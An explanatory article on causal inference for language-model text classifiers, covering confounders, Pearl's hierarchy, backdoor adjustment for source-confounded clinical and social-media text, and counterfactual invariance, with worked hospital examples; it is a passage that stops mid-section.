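# Backdoor adjustment and counterfactual reasoning for confounding, fairness and robustness in large language models

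## Causal graphs, confounders and the three kinds of causal question

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another. Ordinary statistics studies which things tend to occur together, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, people in hospital die more often than people at home, but closing hospitals would not save lives. Language models learn from what occurs together in text, so they pick up misleading correlations along with useful ones. Researchers have applied two causal methods, backdoor adjustment and counterfactual reasoning, to try to make the models fairer, more robust (reliable when the data change) and easier to interpret.

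A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To compute these probabilities, it converts the text layer by layer into long lists of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these conversions, until its predictions match a large body of text. Two common ways to apply the model to a particular task are prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the user writes instructions into the input, sometimes with a few solved examples, and leaves the weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights by training the network further on examples of the task.

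The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) points out that fine-tuning and automatic prompt tuning both minimise average error on the training examples. Either method can therefore exploit any pattern that lowers this error, even one unrelated to the task. Training on human preferences, the step that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had not solved this problem by 2023. The survey reports that in the developers' own evaluations, this training made answers more truthful and less toxic but did not reduce bias towards social groups.

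### Two hospitals

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to read doctors' notes and report whether the patient has a diagnosis of heart failure. The notes come from two hospitals, North and South, with 1,000 patients each (the numbers are invented). North scans every patient's heart, and its doctors diagnose heart failure in 600 of them. South scans only on request, and its doctors diagnose it in 100. The phrase "seen on rounds" opens 90% of the notes at North and 10% at South, regardless of the patient's condition.

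Patients with the diagnosis account for 55% of the 1,000 notes with the phrase and 15% of the 1,000 notes without it, so a model trained for small average error will use the phrase. But the phrase does not help predict the diagnosis within either hospital, since 60% of patients at North and 10% at South have the diagnosis whether or not their notes contain it. The phrase is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the patient's heart.

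Suppose South now buys a scanner and begins to diagnose at North's rate. Of the notes without the phrase, 60% then belong to patients with the diagnosis, and a model trained when that share was 15% will miss many of them. This is a confounding shift, a change between training and use in the strength of the association between the label and the hospital. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) addresses this problem in real clinical notes from several institutions.

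A causal graph shows such a situation with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here arrows run from hospital to diagnosis and from hospital to phrase, but not between diagnosis and phrase. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. (Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any variable that produces a spurious correlation.) The route from the phrase back to the hospital and on to the diagnosis is a backdoor path, a non-causal connection that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. Backdoor adjustment blocks this path by comparing notes from the same hospital, then averaging the results over all hospitals. It is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

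A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy by supplying vitamin C. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses heart failure will often prescribe a diuretic, and the drug's name ends up in the note, so the prescription mediates part of the diagnosis's effect on the text. Analysts hold confounders fixed to remove a distortion, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the effect they are studying.

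A structural causal model goes further than the graph. It has an equation for every variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved noise. Leaving out the prescription, the two hospitals need four:

- Hospital: H := U_H
- Diagnosis: D := 1 if U_D is below 0.6 at North or below 0.1 at South, and otherwise 0
- Phrase: S := 1 if U_S is below 0.9 at North or below 0.1 at South, and otherwise 0
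- Text of the note: T := f(D, S, U_T)

Each U is noise and stands for everything about the case that the model leaves out. U_D and U_S are random numbers between 0 and 1. One can think of U_D as how faint the patient's signs are, with North's scanner picking up fainter ones. The symbol := marks an assignment, as in a computer program. Ganguly and colleagues warn against reading these lines as algebraic equations that can be solved for any variable. The example shows why, since changing the diagnosis does not move the patient to another hospital, even though moving the patient may change the diagnosis.

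The arrow between label and text can point either way. In the equations above, the doctor reaches a diagnosis and then writes the note, so the label causes the text. If the label is instead a billing code that a clerk assigns after reading the note, the text causes the label. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, sorted common language tasks by this distinction and concluded from a meta-analysis of over 130 published studies that the direction significantly affects what kinds of training work. The direction also affects adjustment. Liu and colleagues explain that when hidden features of the world produce the text, a direct adjustment would need those features, which nobody has recorded. Researchers who use backdoor adjustment have therefore tended to assume, often without saying so, that the label follows from what a reader gets out of the text, which makes the text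 the cause whose effect they estimate.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of this formalism. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It is popularly known as the ladder of causation, so its levels are also called rungs.

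Association is about seeing, for example how common the diagnosis is among notes that contain the phrase. This is P(D = 1 | S = 1), the probability of the diagnosis given the phrase, and counting the notes is enough to find that it is 55%. Pearl places nearly all machine learning, including deep learning, on this rung. He argues that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without referring to anything outside them, cannot move beyond this rung however clever its objective.

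An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. Suppose new software puts the phrase at the top of every note. Pearl writes this as do(S = 1), which means replacing the model's equation for S with S := 1. The hospital no longer affects whether the phrase appears, so the arrow from hospital to phrase disappears. The number of diagnoses is still 700 among 2,000 patients, so P(D = 1 | do(S = 1)) is 35%. The probability is also 35% if the software deletes the phrase from every note, so the whole gap between 55% and 15% came from the hospital.

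Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already turned out one way. A patient at North received the diagnosis. Would she have received it at South? It would be a mistake to answer with South's rate of 10%, because her diagnosis at North is evidence about her. The standard calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. She got the diagnosis at North, so her U_D lies somewhere below 0.6.
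2. Action: change one thing. The equation for the hospital becomes H := South, and the other equations stay.
3. Prediction: recompute with her own noise. South's doctors make the diagnosis when U_D is below 0.1, and a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6 falls there one time in six.

Her chance is about 17%. The general notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), which is the probability that the outcome would have been y if the cause had been x, given that the cause was actually x′ and the outcome was y′.

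Natural direct and indirect effects also belong on this rung because their definitions combine two situations that no single patient can be in at once. The natural direct effect of the diagnosis on the note is the change in the note when the diagnosis changes but the prescription stays what it would have been under the original diagnosis. The natural indirect effect is the change in the note when the diagnosis stays the same but the prescription changes to what it would have been under the other diagnosis.

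With language models, the counterfactual of interest is usually a text, such as this note as a doctor at South would have written it about the same patient. Abduction would have to recover everything about the patient and the writer that the hospital did not affect. Nobody has the true equations for that, and much of the difference between counterfactual methods is in what they use instead.

### Why the higher rungs cost more

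Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Suppose the developer has only two columns of data, phrase and diagnosis. The figures of 55% and 15% could arise because the hospital influences both columns. They could equally arise because a clerk who sees "seen on rounds" is quicker to enter a diagnosis. Deleting the phrase would change nothing in the first situation and would lower the number of diagnoses in the second, but the data would look the same in both, however many rows the developer collected. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states more generally that going from interventional facts to observational ones always loses information.

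Adding a third column for the hospital helps, provided that nothing else affects both phrase and diagnosis. The developer can only partly check this condition. The graph has no arrow between phrase and diagnosis, so the two should be unrelated within each hospital, and the data would show it if they were not. But to estimate an effect that the phrase might have on the diagnosis, the developer must add an arrow from one to the other, and then every pair of variables is connected. Pearl shows that such a graph has no testable implications. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumptions behind the graph, especially the assumption that the hospital is the only common cause.

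A randomised experiment removes the need for that assumption. If a coin toss decides whether each patient goes to North or South, the diagnosis rates will be 60% and 10%, regardless of any confounders. The experiment still cannot answer the question about the patient at North, because nobody can send her to both hospitals. The 17% came from assuming, in the equation for D, that doctors at both hospitals use the same signs and that North's catch fainter ones. If South's doctors used unrelated signs, the answer would be 10%. If they caught only the patients with the faintest signs, it would be zero. All three versions of the equation predict the same experimental results, so the experiment cannot show which is right.

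*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that interventional facts determine counterfactual ones in a model with no randomness. Otherwise, the analyst has to defend the model's equations, and Liu and colleagues add that counterfactuals often require extrapolating to combinations that the data do not contain.

### What researchers have claimed for causal methods

Liu and colleagues sorted the language-model studies they found by rung. Three studies used interventions to address confounding, two of them through backdoor adjustment. Eleven used counterfactuals, mostly for one of three purposes. For fairness, researchers swapped gendered words in training texts, or estimated how much gender affected a model's output and reduced that effect. For interpretability, they changed individual neurons' activations and observed how the prediction changed. For robustness, they added altered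 examples to the training data, which some wrote by hand and others produced with a fine-tuned GPT-2.

The groups overlap. Liu and colleagues describe training on altered examples twice, once as an imitation of a randomised trial and once as a counterfactual method, and under simplifying assumptions both descriptions lead to the same training objective. Readers can therefore infer little about how much a method assumes from a label such as "counterfactual". Liu and colleagues also found no attempt to build a model that was robust, secure, fair and interpretable at once.

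Two position papers by the same six researchers address that gap. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) examines conflicts between pairs of goals, such as fairness and accuracy or privacy and fairness, and argues that causal methods can ease them. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) offers a common explanation for these conflicts, arguing that each goal is a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. For fairness, the change is in a protected attribute such as sex or race; for robustness, it is in the environment; for privacy, it is the removal of one person's record from the training data. Explainability requires stability under irrelevant changes and a sensible response to relevant ones. Accuracy on the training data conflicts with these demands because it rewards the use of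 every correlation that predicts. If a developer imposes the demands on all correlations alike, they conflict with one another. A causal graph separates the paths along which an influence is acceptable from the rest, so that the developer can block some and keep others. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues call this selective invariance. For large language models, where nobody can write down the full graph, they expect developers to rely mostly on indirect means, such as altered training examples and data from many environments, with explicit causal constraints on particular behaviours.

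They illustrate this with another hospital example, in which a model predicts which simulated patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects readmission legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through the type of insurance. Each hospital's measurements also contain artefacts that predict readmission without reflecting anyone's health. A penalty that made predictions insensitive to age weakened both the legitimate path and the unfair one. Accuracy fell substantially and robustness did not improve. A model that used the causal graph to select its inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on several hospitals, came second on those three measures but did better than the graph-based model at a hospital outside its training data. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a stylised proof of concept, based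 on a single causal model that they chose because it shows the conflicts clearly. They say the main limitation of explicit causal methods is that they depend on a correct graph, since a wrong one can make a model ignore information it should use.

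## Backdoor adjustment for text classifiers with a recorded confounder

Backdoor adjustment needs a record of the confounder for every training document. Developers who merge notes from several hospitals often have one, since they know which hospital sent each note. Whether it is enough to adjust for the hospital depends on the causal graph. To estimate the effect of X on Y, a set of variables Z has to meet two conditions, which together form the backdoor criterion:

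- X does not affect any variable in Z, either directly or through other variables.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow pointing into X.

The first condition keeps mediators out of Z, and the second closes the backdoor paths. When both hold, the developer can calculate the result of an intervention from observed data alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The sum runs over the values of Z, in this case the hospitals. A classifier trained in the usual way estimates P(y | x) instead, which also splits up by hospital:

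P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The two formulas differ only in the weights. The second uses P(z | x), the probability that a note came from hospital z given its text, so the note's wording affects the prediction partly by indicating which hospital it came from. The adjusted formula uses P(z), the hospital's share of all notes, which is the same for every note.

Suppose two equally large hospitals, East and West, diagnose heart failure in 50% and 20% of their patients. The phrase "Seen on rounds" opens 80% of the notes at East and 20% at West, whether or not the patient has the diagnosis. A note with the phrase then has an 80% chance of coming from East, so the ordinary predicted probability of heart failure is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. For a note without the phrase, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. Backdoor adjustment weights each hospital by one half regardless of the phrase,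 so the prediction for both notes is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35.

### Landeiro and Culotta's method

The formula is easy to apply to a single phrase, but a real note contains hundreds of words, and no two notes are alike. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, estimated P(y | x, z) with logistic regression. This model multiplies each feature of a document by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Their text features were simple: one for each word in the vocabulary, with the value 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not. With two hospitals, the method works as follows:

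1. Add two features to every training note, one for each hospital. Set the feature for the note's own hospital to a number v and the other to 0.
2. Fit the logistic regression on the words and the hospital features together. This gives P(y | x, z).
3. Count what share of the training notes came from each hospital. This gives P(z).
4. For a new note, compute the probability of the diagnosis twice, once as if the note had come from East and once as if it had come from West. Average the two, weighted by P(z).

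The developer does not need to know where the new note came from. Suppose the word "oedema" adds 2 to the sum and the note contains nothing else of interest. The note's probability rises from 50% to 88% if it came from East and from 20% to 65% if it came from West, so the model predicts about 76%.

Step 4 does not change how the model ranks notes by their probability of being positive. The hospital features add the same two constants to every note's word score, so a note with a higher word score also scores higher after averaging. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from step 2, where including the hospital features changes the word coefficients.

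The number v controls how much they change. Landeiro and Culotta used L2 regularisation, which penalises the model in proportion to the sum of its squared coefficients. Without this penalty v would make no difference, since the model could offset a feature ten times as large with a coefficient one tenth the size. With the penalty, a larger feature can have the same effect on the prediction while adding less to the penalty. To change the model's weighted sum by 1, a hospital feature with a value of 1 needs a coefficient of 1, which adds 1 unit of penalty. A feature with a value of 10 needs a coefficient of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. A larger v therefore makes the model more likely to account for the difference between hospitals through the hospital features and to leave phrases such as "seen on rounds" with coefficients near zero.

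Machine-learning researchers call this effect undertraining and usually regard it as a fault. Landeiro and Culotta mention an early self-driving system that learned to rely on a ditch beside the road and performed poorly on roads without one. In their method, the hospital features dominate during training, as the ditch did, and the averaging then removes their influence.

Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to predict whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, and adjustment changed the coefficients as intended. They arranged the training data so that 90% of the New Yorkers were men. An ordinary logistic regression gave some weight to words that indicate gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie". Adjustment with v = 10 pushed these coefficients close to zero but shrank those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" only slightly. It also left fewer words with a coefficient of the wrong sign,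 for example words that indicated New York in the combined data but Los Angeles among men and women separately.

### Simulating a confounding shift

Testing such a method requires data in which the confounding changes. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) defines a confounding shift as a difference in P(Y | Z) between training and use, where Z also influences the text.

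They produced shifts of any size by leaving documents out, without relabeling any. Suppose a researcher wants 30% of the men in the training set and 90% of the men in the test set to live in New York. For the training set, she keeps three men from New York for every seven from Los Angeles, and seven women from New York for every three from Los Angeles. For the test set, she uses ratios of nine to one for men and one to nine for women. Half the users in each set are still men and half still live in New York, so any loss of accuracy comes from the changed link between gender and city. Strong correlations leave fewer documents to work with.

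Landeiro and Culotta varied the bias from 10% to 90% in both the training and test sets, using 6,000 Twitter users and a collection of 50,000 film reviews. The review task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. On Twitter, adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points when there was no shift and raised it by about 20 when the correlation reversed, in one setting from 60% to 81%. Across the different sizes of shift in both datasets, the adjusted model was significantly better in 19 comparisons and the ordinary model in 8, with no significant difference in the other 5.

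The strongest competing method, which is much simpler, discards training documents until every combination of label and confounder is equally common. This removes the correlation between the two before training. The method did as well as adjustment on Twitter under the largest shifts, but it was about ten points worse on the film reviews, because positive reviews of horror films were so rare that balancing the data meant discarding most of it.

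Two further tests used shifts that occurred naturally. In the Canadian parliament, the Liberals governed during the 36th term and the Conservatives during the 39th. Landeiro and Culotta trained classifiers to identify a speaker's party from speeches in the earlier term, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. Adjustment was impossible with this data alone, because all the Liberals were in government and all the Conservatives were in opposition. With five examples from the later term added, training on the balanced subsample gave results 5 to 15 points better than the other methods. Adjustment did better than the balanced subsample once 58 later examples were included.

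The other natural test used tweets by members of the US Congress. Each tweet was labeled with its sender's party and might or might not be about health care. The classifiers were trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from January 2014 to August 2016. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The unadjusted model's F1 score fell from 0.785 without a shift to 0.64 at the largest shift. The adjusted model scored about the same as the unadjusted one without a shift and 0.08 higher at the largest shift.

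### Choosing the strength and the variables

A developer cannot know in advance how far the data will shift, so Landeiro and Culotta suggest choosing v by rehearsal. The developer splits the training data into many pairs of small training and validation sets, each with a different simulated shift, and fits a model on every pair for each candidate v. The chosen v is the one with the highest value of

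mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

The developer sets λ to balance average score against steady performance. With the default of 1, the procedure chose v = 10 for the Twitter data. A high λ, which favours the average score, gave v = 5, and a λ near zero, which favours steadiness, gave v = 50. A weak adjustment helped little under large shifts. Accuracy stayed low for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 points and began to level off at about v = 10.

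Errors in the recorded confounder weaken the method. When Landeiro and Culotta assigned the wrong gender to a growing share of Twitter users, the adjusted model gradually lost its F1 advantage, which was 0.82 to 0.78 with correct records. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the approach to unrecorded confounders, which a model has to predict.

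Adjusting for the wrong variable can also do harm. On reviews from the website Yelp, adjusting for whether a business served food improved F1 by up to 20% under a shift, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender made predictions slightly worse. Landeiro and Culotta explain the difference through omitted variable bias, the error in a coefficient that comes from leaving a confounder out of a regression. Suppose the label follows the linear equation y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z, and the confounder is related to the text by z = δ₀ + δ₁x, ignoring noise. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

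y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x

Omitting the confounder biases the coefficient of x by β₂δ₁, the confounder's link to the label multiplied by its link to the text. Men and women wrote such similar Yelp reviews that a classifier trained to tell them apart reached an F1 of only 0.64. Because δ₁ was close to zero, there was little bias to correct, and adding gender features gave the model an opportunity to overfit. Developers should therefore check whether the text predicts a variable before adjusting for it.

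### Clinical notes from two institutions

Xiruo Ding and colleagues applied the method to medical text in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They used 4,405 social history sections from clinical notes. Of these, 2,528 came from patients with chronic pain at the University of Washington Medical Center, and 1,877 came from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The task was to detect mentions of current or past drug abuse, which medical students had found in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. This gap is probably mostly due to how the notes were chosen, since the people who assembled the collection deliberately searched for notes that mentioned risk factors and sampled differently at the two sites.

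Ding's team measured shift by α, the positive rate in the MIMIC notes divided by the rate in the Washington notes. They sampled training sets with rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the same as West and East in the worked example, so α was 0.4. In a test set with a lower α, site and label are correlated in the same direction but more strongly. The correlation disappears at α = 1 and reverses above 1. The team varied α in the test set and the proportion of notes from each site, which gave 1,287 settings, each with 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes. They ran each setting five times with v = 10.

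They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall at each point in a list of test notes ranked from highest to lowest predicted probability. Precision is the share of notes up to that point that are truly positive, and recall is the share of all positives that have appeared by then. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1.

With single words as features, the adjusted model scored between 0.90 and 0.94, while the unadjusted one ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The unadjusted model was better by 0.01 to 0.02 when α in the test set was below its training value. As α rose above that value, the unadjusted model soon fell behind, and the adjusted model led by 0.02 to 0.04 at the highest α. The team then replaced the words with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a small language model that, in the version used, converts a passage into 384 numbers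 representing its meaning. The unadjusted model again led by 0.01 to 0.02 when α was below its training value, and the adjusted model led by 0.04 to 0.06 at the highest α. Even with adjustment, performance declined more under a shift in α with embeddings than with single words.

### Why adjustment can lose

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* leaves open why the method helped in only one direction. The worked example suggests an answer. The phrase "seen on rounds" indicates that a note came from East, so it is evidence about the diagnosis as long as East diagnoses more patients than West. An adjusted model ignores this evidence, which means it loses useful information when the correlation continues but avoids a mistake when the correlation reverses.

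The table compares the two models' predictions from the worked example after the hospitals' rates have changed. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The unadjusted model always predicts 0.44 or 0.26, and the adjusted model always predicts 0.35.

| Rates in use (East, West) | True rate with the phrase | True rate without it | Unadjusted error | Adjusted error |
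|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% (stronger) | 50% | 20% | 0.209 | 0.228 |
| 50%, 20% (as in training) | 44% | 26% | 0.219 | 0.228 |
| 35%, 35% (gone) | 35% | 35% | 0.236 | 0.228 |
| 20%, 50% (reversed) | 26% | 44% | 0.252 | 0.228 |

The adjusted error is the same in every row. Adjustment raises the error by 0.008 if the hospitals' rates stay the same and lowers it by 0.024 if the hospitals swap rates. The adjusted and unadjusted errors are equal when the gap between the hospitals' rates shrinks to half its size in training. Real notes also contain words that describe the patient, so a classifier trained on them depends less on the phrase than this one does, but the pattern is the same in the clinical data.

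If this explanation is right, it should not matter which hospital has the higher rate. Ding's team tested this in a later study by reversing the training data, so that MIMIC had three times Washington's positive rate. The results were approximately a mirror image of the earlier ones.

A developer who expects the training correlation to last therefore has no reason to adjust if accuracy is the only goal. In the clinical data, the correlation came from how people had selected notes for annotation. A hospital that used the classifier would select its notes differently, so there was little reason to expect the correlation to last.

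### Embeddings from larger models

In a later study, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether larger language models would make adjustment unnecessary. These models were trained on so much text from elsewhere that they might be less sensitive to one hospital's phrasing. The team took embeddings from three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models, and averaged them over all the tokens in a note. They left the language model unchanged and, as before, used logistic regression to make the predictions.

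Ding and colleagues measured robustness as the slope of a straight line fitted to AUPRC against the logarithm of α in the test set. A slope of zero means the shift has no overall effect on performance. They trained with α = 0.33, so a negative slope means performance falls as the training correlation weakens and reverses. They repeated the experiment on hate speech, combining examples that annotators wrote for a research dataset with posts from a white supremacist forum. The table gives the slopes for clinical notes with 20% positives and for hate speech with 44% positives.

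| Text features | Clinical notes, unadjusted | Clinical notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | −0.016 | 0.009 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2-7B | −0.012 | 0.007 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2-13B | −0.012 | 0.006 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2-70B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

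On the clinical notes, adjustment helped Sentence-BERT most, shrinking the absolute value of its slope from 0.035 to 0.005. Llama 2-7B gained little because its slope was only 0.012 before adjustment and 0.007 in the opposite direction afterward. On hate speech, Llama 2 was about as sensitive to the shift as a classifier using single words, and adjustment removed only around half of its slope. The 70-billion-parameter version was no more robust than the 7-billion-parameter one.

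Adjusted models that used single words had some of the flattest slopes, but on hate speech their AUPRC was well below that of the models with embeddings. A developer who chose by slope alone would therefore pick a model whose performance is consistent but poor.

Ding and colleagues suggest that embeddings benefit less because they depend heavily on context. When each word has its own coefficient, the regression can shrink the one for "seen on rounds" and leave the one for "heroin" unchanged. An embedding spreads both over many numbers, so a coefficient that reflects the hospital's style may also reflect some of the content. Ding and colleagues also kept v at 10 throughout, although the embeddings ranged from 384 numbers to 8,192, and the best value for each size is unknown.

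Both clinical studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their language models are several generations old and only converted text into numbers for a separate classifier. Fine-tuning changes the language model itself, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) left this form of backdoor adjustment out of its main comparison because the method was not designed for fine-tuning.

### Is the adjustment causal?

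Landeiro and Culotta borrowed a formula for causal effects, but they do not claim to estimate a causal effect. In their 2016 study they reject the idea that people acquire a label by using a particular word. Living in Los Angeles makes people tweet about the Dodgers, but tweeting about the Dodgers does not make them move there, so the arrow runs from the label to the text. This arrow is a path into X that no choice of Z can block, so the text and the label fail the backdoor criterion. Taken literally, P(y | do(x)) would be the same for every user, because inserting words into someone's tweets does not change where they live. Landeiro and Culotta call their text classification graph "non-causal", and Ding's team adopted the same description.

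The clinical notes are a less clear case. Medical students labelled each note after reading it, so the text caused the label, though not the patient's drug use. If the students applied the same standard to both hospitals, the hospital could affect the label only through the text, and a classifier that read as well as the students would not need to adjust for the hospital. Confounding is still a problem because a classifier trained on 2,000 examples cannot reliably tell which words the students were responding to.

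The method's robustness has a simpler explanation that does not involve interventions. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive label (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a negative one) are the sum of two terms:

log [P(y=1 | x, z) / P(y=0 | x, z)] = log [P(y=1 | z) / P(y=0 | z)] + log [P(x | y=1, z) / P(x | y=0, z)]

The first term is how common the label is at the hospital. The second is how much more likely this text is in a positive note from that hospital than in a negative one. Logistic regression with hospital features can learn the first term through those features and the second through the words. A confounding shift changes the first term but not the second, so the model's ranking of the notes still makes sense. For "seen on rounds", the second term is zero because the phrase is equally common in positive and negative notes within each hospital.

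This argument assumes that P(x | y, z) stays the same, meaning that doctors at each hospital keep writing about patients with and without the diagnosis in the same way. The assumption holds in the simulated shifts because they change how many notes come from each combination of label and source but draw the notes from the same collection, so the wording within each combination changes only by chance. It might not hold if a hospital bought a scanner and began to diagnose milder cases of heart failure, since its notes on patients with the diagnosis would then include those cases. The tweets from Congress are a harder test, because politicians could change what they wrote as well as how often they wrote about health care. Adjustment still helped there, though less than in the most extreme simulations, where the shifts were larger.

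## Training and prompting models to ignore the source of a text

In logistic regression, backdoor adjustment gathers the source's influence in the source features and then averages it out. Fine-tuning changes millions of weights in the network that processes the text, and nothing keeps the source's influence in one place. Tan and colleagues still tried the method on BERT, a small language model from 2018, by giving the network an extra input for the source. When they reversed the correlation between source and label, accuracy on the clinical notes about drug abuse was 0.52 in the group the model handled worst, compared with 0.83 for ordinary fine-tuning. Adjustment did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the four other datasets and better on two. However, Tan and colleagues tuned the settings of ordinary fine-tuning and left those of adjustment at their defaults.

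Most work on fine-tuned and prompted models therefore drops the summation formula and starts from a requirement on the model's predictions.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined this requirement. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if its source had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the source Z if

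f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

In the hospital example, the model has to give the same answer for a note from East and for the note that a doctor at West would have written about the same patient. Nobody has the second note, so a developer cannot check the requirement directly. Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences that would show up in ordinary data. They found two, and which one holds depends on the causal graph (⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among cases with the same"):

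- If the label causes the text, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among patients with the same diagnosis, predictions have the same distribution at every hospital.
- If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the source, then f(X) ⊥ Z. Predictions have the same distribution at every hospital, whatever the diagnoses.

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the source does not affect. When the label causes the text, this part still reflects the diagnosis. Predictions will therefore differ between hospitals with different diagnosis rates, and the difference disappears only among patients with the same diagnosis. When the text causes the label, this part of the text is unrelated to the source to begin with. (If the correlation instead comes from how people selected texts for the dataset, the condition with Y applies in this direction too, provided the correlation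 is purely spurious.)

Enforcing either condition when the other is the right one does harm. Suppose two hospitals, East and West, have 100 patients each, 50 patients at East and 20 at West have heart failure, and the doctors' diagnoses shape the notes. A perfect classifier flags 50 patients at East and 20 at West, which satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. But f(X) ⊥ Z requires flagging the same number at both hospitals, so any classifier that satisfies it misclassifies at least 30 of the 200 patients.

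The opposite mistake can occur with a model that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful and that should ignore how positive the review is. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and also vote reviews helpful more often. Positive reviews then need less substance to be voted helpful, so among the reviews voted helpful, the positive ones have less substance on average. A model that judges only substance gives them lower scores and violates f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Training it to satisfy that condition would teach it to raise a review's score for being positive.

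Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to minimise its prediction error plus λ times a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. A marginal penalty is the MMD between the predictions for the two values of Z, while a conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs calculated separately for each label.

They tested both the marginal and the conditional penalty on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test, they planted a marker by replacing words such as "the" with variants such as "thexxxxx", then trained the model to predict the reviewer's rating, which causes the text. Switching the marker changed the predicted rating in as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. In another test, the model had to ignore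 sentiment while predicting whether a product was tagged as clothing, which also causes the text. The marginal penalty made these predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty. When the task was to predict helpfulness votes, which the text causes, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation shifted from the one in training. The model without a penalty did worse than chance once the correlation had reversed far enough.

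Satisfying the right independence condition does not make a model counterfactually invariant. Suppose a classifier flags half the notes at each hospital. The totals would be the same whether every note would get the same answer at the other hospital or every note would get the opposite one. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of such conditions bounds how often a binary classifier's answer would stay the same if the source changed. They also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that the source does not affect, so if a hospital's style influences every feature of its notes, the only invariant predictor gives every patient the same answer.

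However, this independence can be enough to protect a model against a confounding shift. If predictions depend on the source only through the label, the error rates for positive and negative notes stay the same when the number of positive notes from each hospital changes. Like backdoor adjustment, this requires each hospital to keep describing patients with and without the diagnosis in the same way.

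### Invariant learning against rebalancing

Tan and colleagues adopted f(X) ⊥ Z | Y as the objective for a shift between sources, meaning that the prediction f(X) should be independent of the source Z given the label Y. Their proof covers the case where the label causes the text. It also covers the case where the text causes the label, but only if changing the source would never change the label. That condition is hard to reconcile with their causal graph, which has an arrow from source to label. They acknowledge that the objective should be f(X) ⊥ Z if the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links label and source.

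Their software, DeconDTN-Toolkit, samples datasets with a chosen correlation between source and label and applies methods meant to remove its influence. They used it to compare 18 ways of fine-tuning BERT on six tasks. In the training data, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this ratio.
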